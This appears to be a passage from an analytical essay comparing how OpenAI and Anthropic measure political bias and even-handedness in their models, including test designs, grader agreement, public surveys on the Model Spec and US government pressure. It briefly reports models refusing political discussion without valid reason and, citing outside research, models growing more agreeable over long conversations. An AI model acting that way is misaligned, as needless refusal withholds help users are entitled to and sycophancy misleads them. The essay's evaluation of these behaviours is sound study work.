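Anthropic does not mention distributional labels, or training on the spread of annotators' judgments, in its account of this training, and neither does OpenAI in its account of reducing political bias. Companies publish little about how they combine votes, so these omissions don't show that either company discards the spread. The safer inference is that on contested political questions a written rule mostly determines what the model is trained to do, and the label format matters less than it would if annotators voted according to their own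 opinions.

Infobae reports that OpenAI is also exploring new ways to train models to learn the five values around which it has reorganised the Spec, and to understand the principles that follow from them.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from strongly worded liberal to neutral to strongly worded conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly worded conservative question begins from the claim that the country is being invaded.

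GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then scored each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, with lower scores better:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The list largely restates OpenAI's rules. A response that argued against eating meat would lose points if the user had asked an open question about meat, but not if the user had asked for that argument. Under the test, the substance of an answer should also stay the same whichever way the question leans, although the model may mirror the user's tone.

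OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. The worst scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts moved them further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones. When the models showed bias, they most often expressed an opinion, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language, and they rarely refused.

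The scores are hard to interpret because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The company estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If 1% were political and all the biased responses were among them, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

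### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

To test whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair approached the same topic from different sides. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One prompt in a pair might request an essay arguing that eating meat is wrong, and the other an essay arguing that it is not. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.

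Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. The table shows the share of pairs it judged even-handed and the system prompt each model received.

| Model | Even-handed | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's published prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's, with instructions to be even-handed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's, with instructions to be even-handed |
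| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's published prompt |

Anthropic says that the differences among the top four are too small to matter. It also says that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. This makes the comparison between Claude and GPT-5 less informative, because the Claude models had instructions on the behaviour being tested and GPT-5 had none. Gemini also had none but still did well.

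This measure mainly tests steering, because a model can score well by arguing each side equally hard when asked. A second measure recorded how often a response acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. A higher score is not always better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want opposing arguments in it, but someone who asks an open question usually should get them. An average over both kinds of request cannot show whether a model responded appropriately to each.

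The third measure was the refusal rate, which was highest for Llama 4 at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok 4.

### How far to trust the results

Each company wrote its own standard, ran its own test and used its own model as the main grader. OpenAI compared only its own models.

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the pairs they both graded and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models grade more consistently than people. But models trained on similar material may share a blind spot, so their agreement doesn't show that their grades are accurate. The human graders also disagreed about even-handedness itself on roughly one pair in seven, and a test that reports one verdict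 per pair leaves that disagreement out, just as a hard label does.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how much the grader can matter. GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and disagreed most with Claude over Llama 4. It sometimes called a pair even-handed when one of the responses seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Claude's grading seems better here, because giving one side a full essay and the other a polite non-answer is clearly unequal treatment. Still, Llama 4's score, the lowest in the table, depends partly on that judgment.

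Both tests mostly concern American politics in short exchanges, and Anthropic acknowledges that it examined one response to one prompt at a time. That leaves out long conversations, where Jain and colleagues found that some models become more agreeable. The tests are also a year old, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

Research from outside the two companies is less reassuring. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in either test, treated Islam and Christianity differently. They also found that Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude somewhat less helpful. The approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected offer a standard that does not depend on a company's own definition of neutrality. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and it published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could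 repeat or change the test.

### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI compared their preferences with the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, and found that people largely agreed with it. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some of the rules.

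These rankings have the same form as preference labels. Four ranked answers give six pairwise comparisons, so each person supplied between 30 and 120 comparisons, along with reasons, which ordinary labels lack. A developer could have turned the rankings into soft labels, which record the share of people who prefer each answer, and trained a model on them. OpenAI says it instead used them to find where its written rules and public opinion diverge. It then decided whether to rewrite the rule. In its September 2025 release notes, OpenAI credits this process with several improvements to the Spec's wording.

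Suppose 65% of participants had preferred answers that follow an existing rule and 35% had preferred answers that break it. Training on soft labels would have built that split into the reward model, where it would have been hard to see. Under OpenAI's approach, the company either keeps the rule or changes it, and anyone can read the result. The 35% may still lose, but they can object to a specific sentence in the rule.

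A weakness of this approach is that OpenAI alone decides which disagreements lead to a change, even though it opens its account by writing that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. A sample of about 1,000 people is large enough to measure a global split to within a few percentage points if it is representative, but it includes few participants from any one country. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can check whether OpenAI overlooked a disagreement that the overall figures hide.

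### Pressure from governments

The United States government, a large potential customer, has its own view of neutrality. A July 2025 executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

A rule about what the government buys need not determine what other customers get. Operators can already configure a model for their own purposes, so a company could sell a government agency a version with its own instructions. But the company may prefer one default for all customers because that is simpler to build and test. The purchasing rule could then change the answers given to people who have no connection with the government.

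The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that something like this has happened. It interprets Anthropic's training, particularly the trait about traditional values, as a way to bring Claude into line with current US political demands. The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic says it began training on such traits in early 2024, well over a year before the order, but it added the even-handedness instructions to Claude's system prompt and published its test after the order, in the second half of 2025. Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Commercial, political and principled reasons could all have led to the same rule, so the rule does not show which mattered most.
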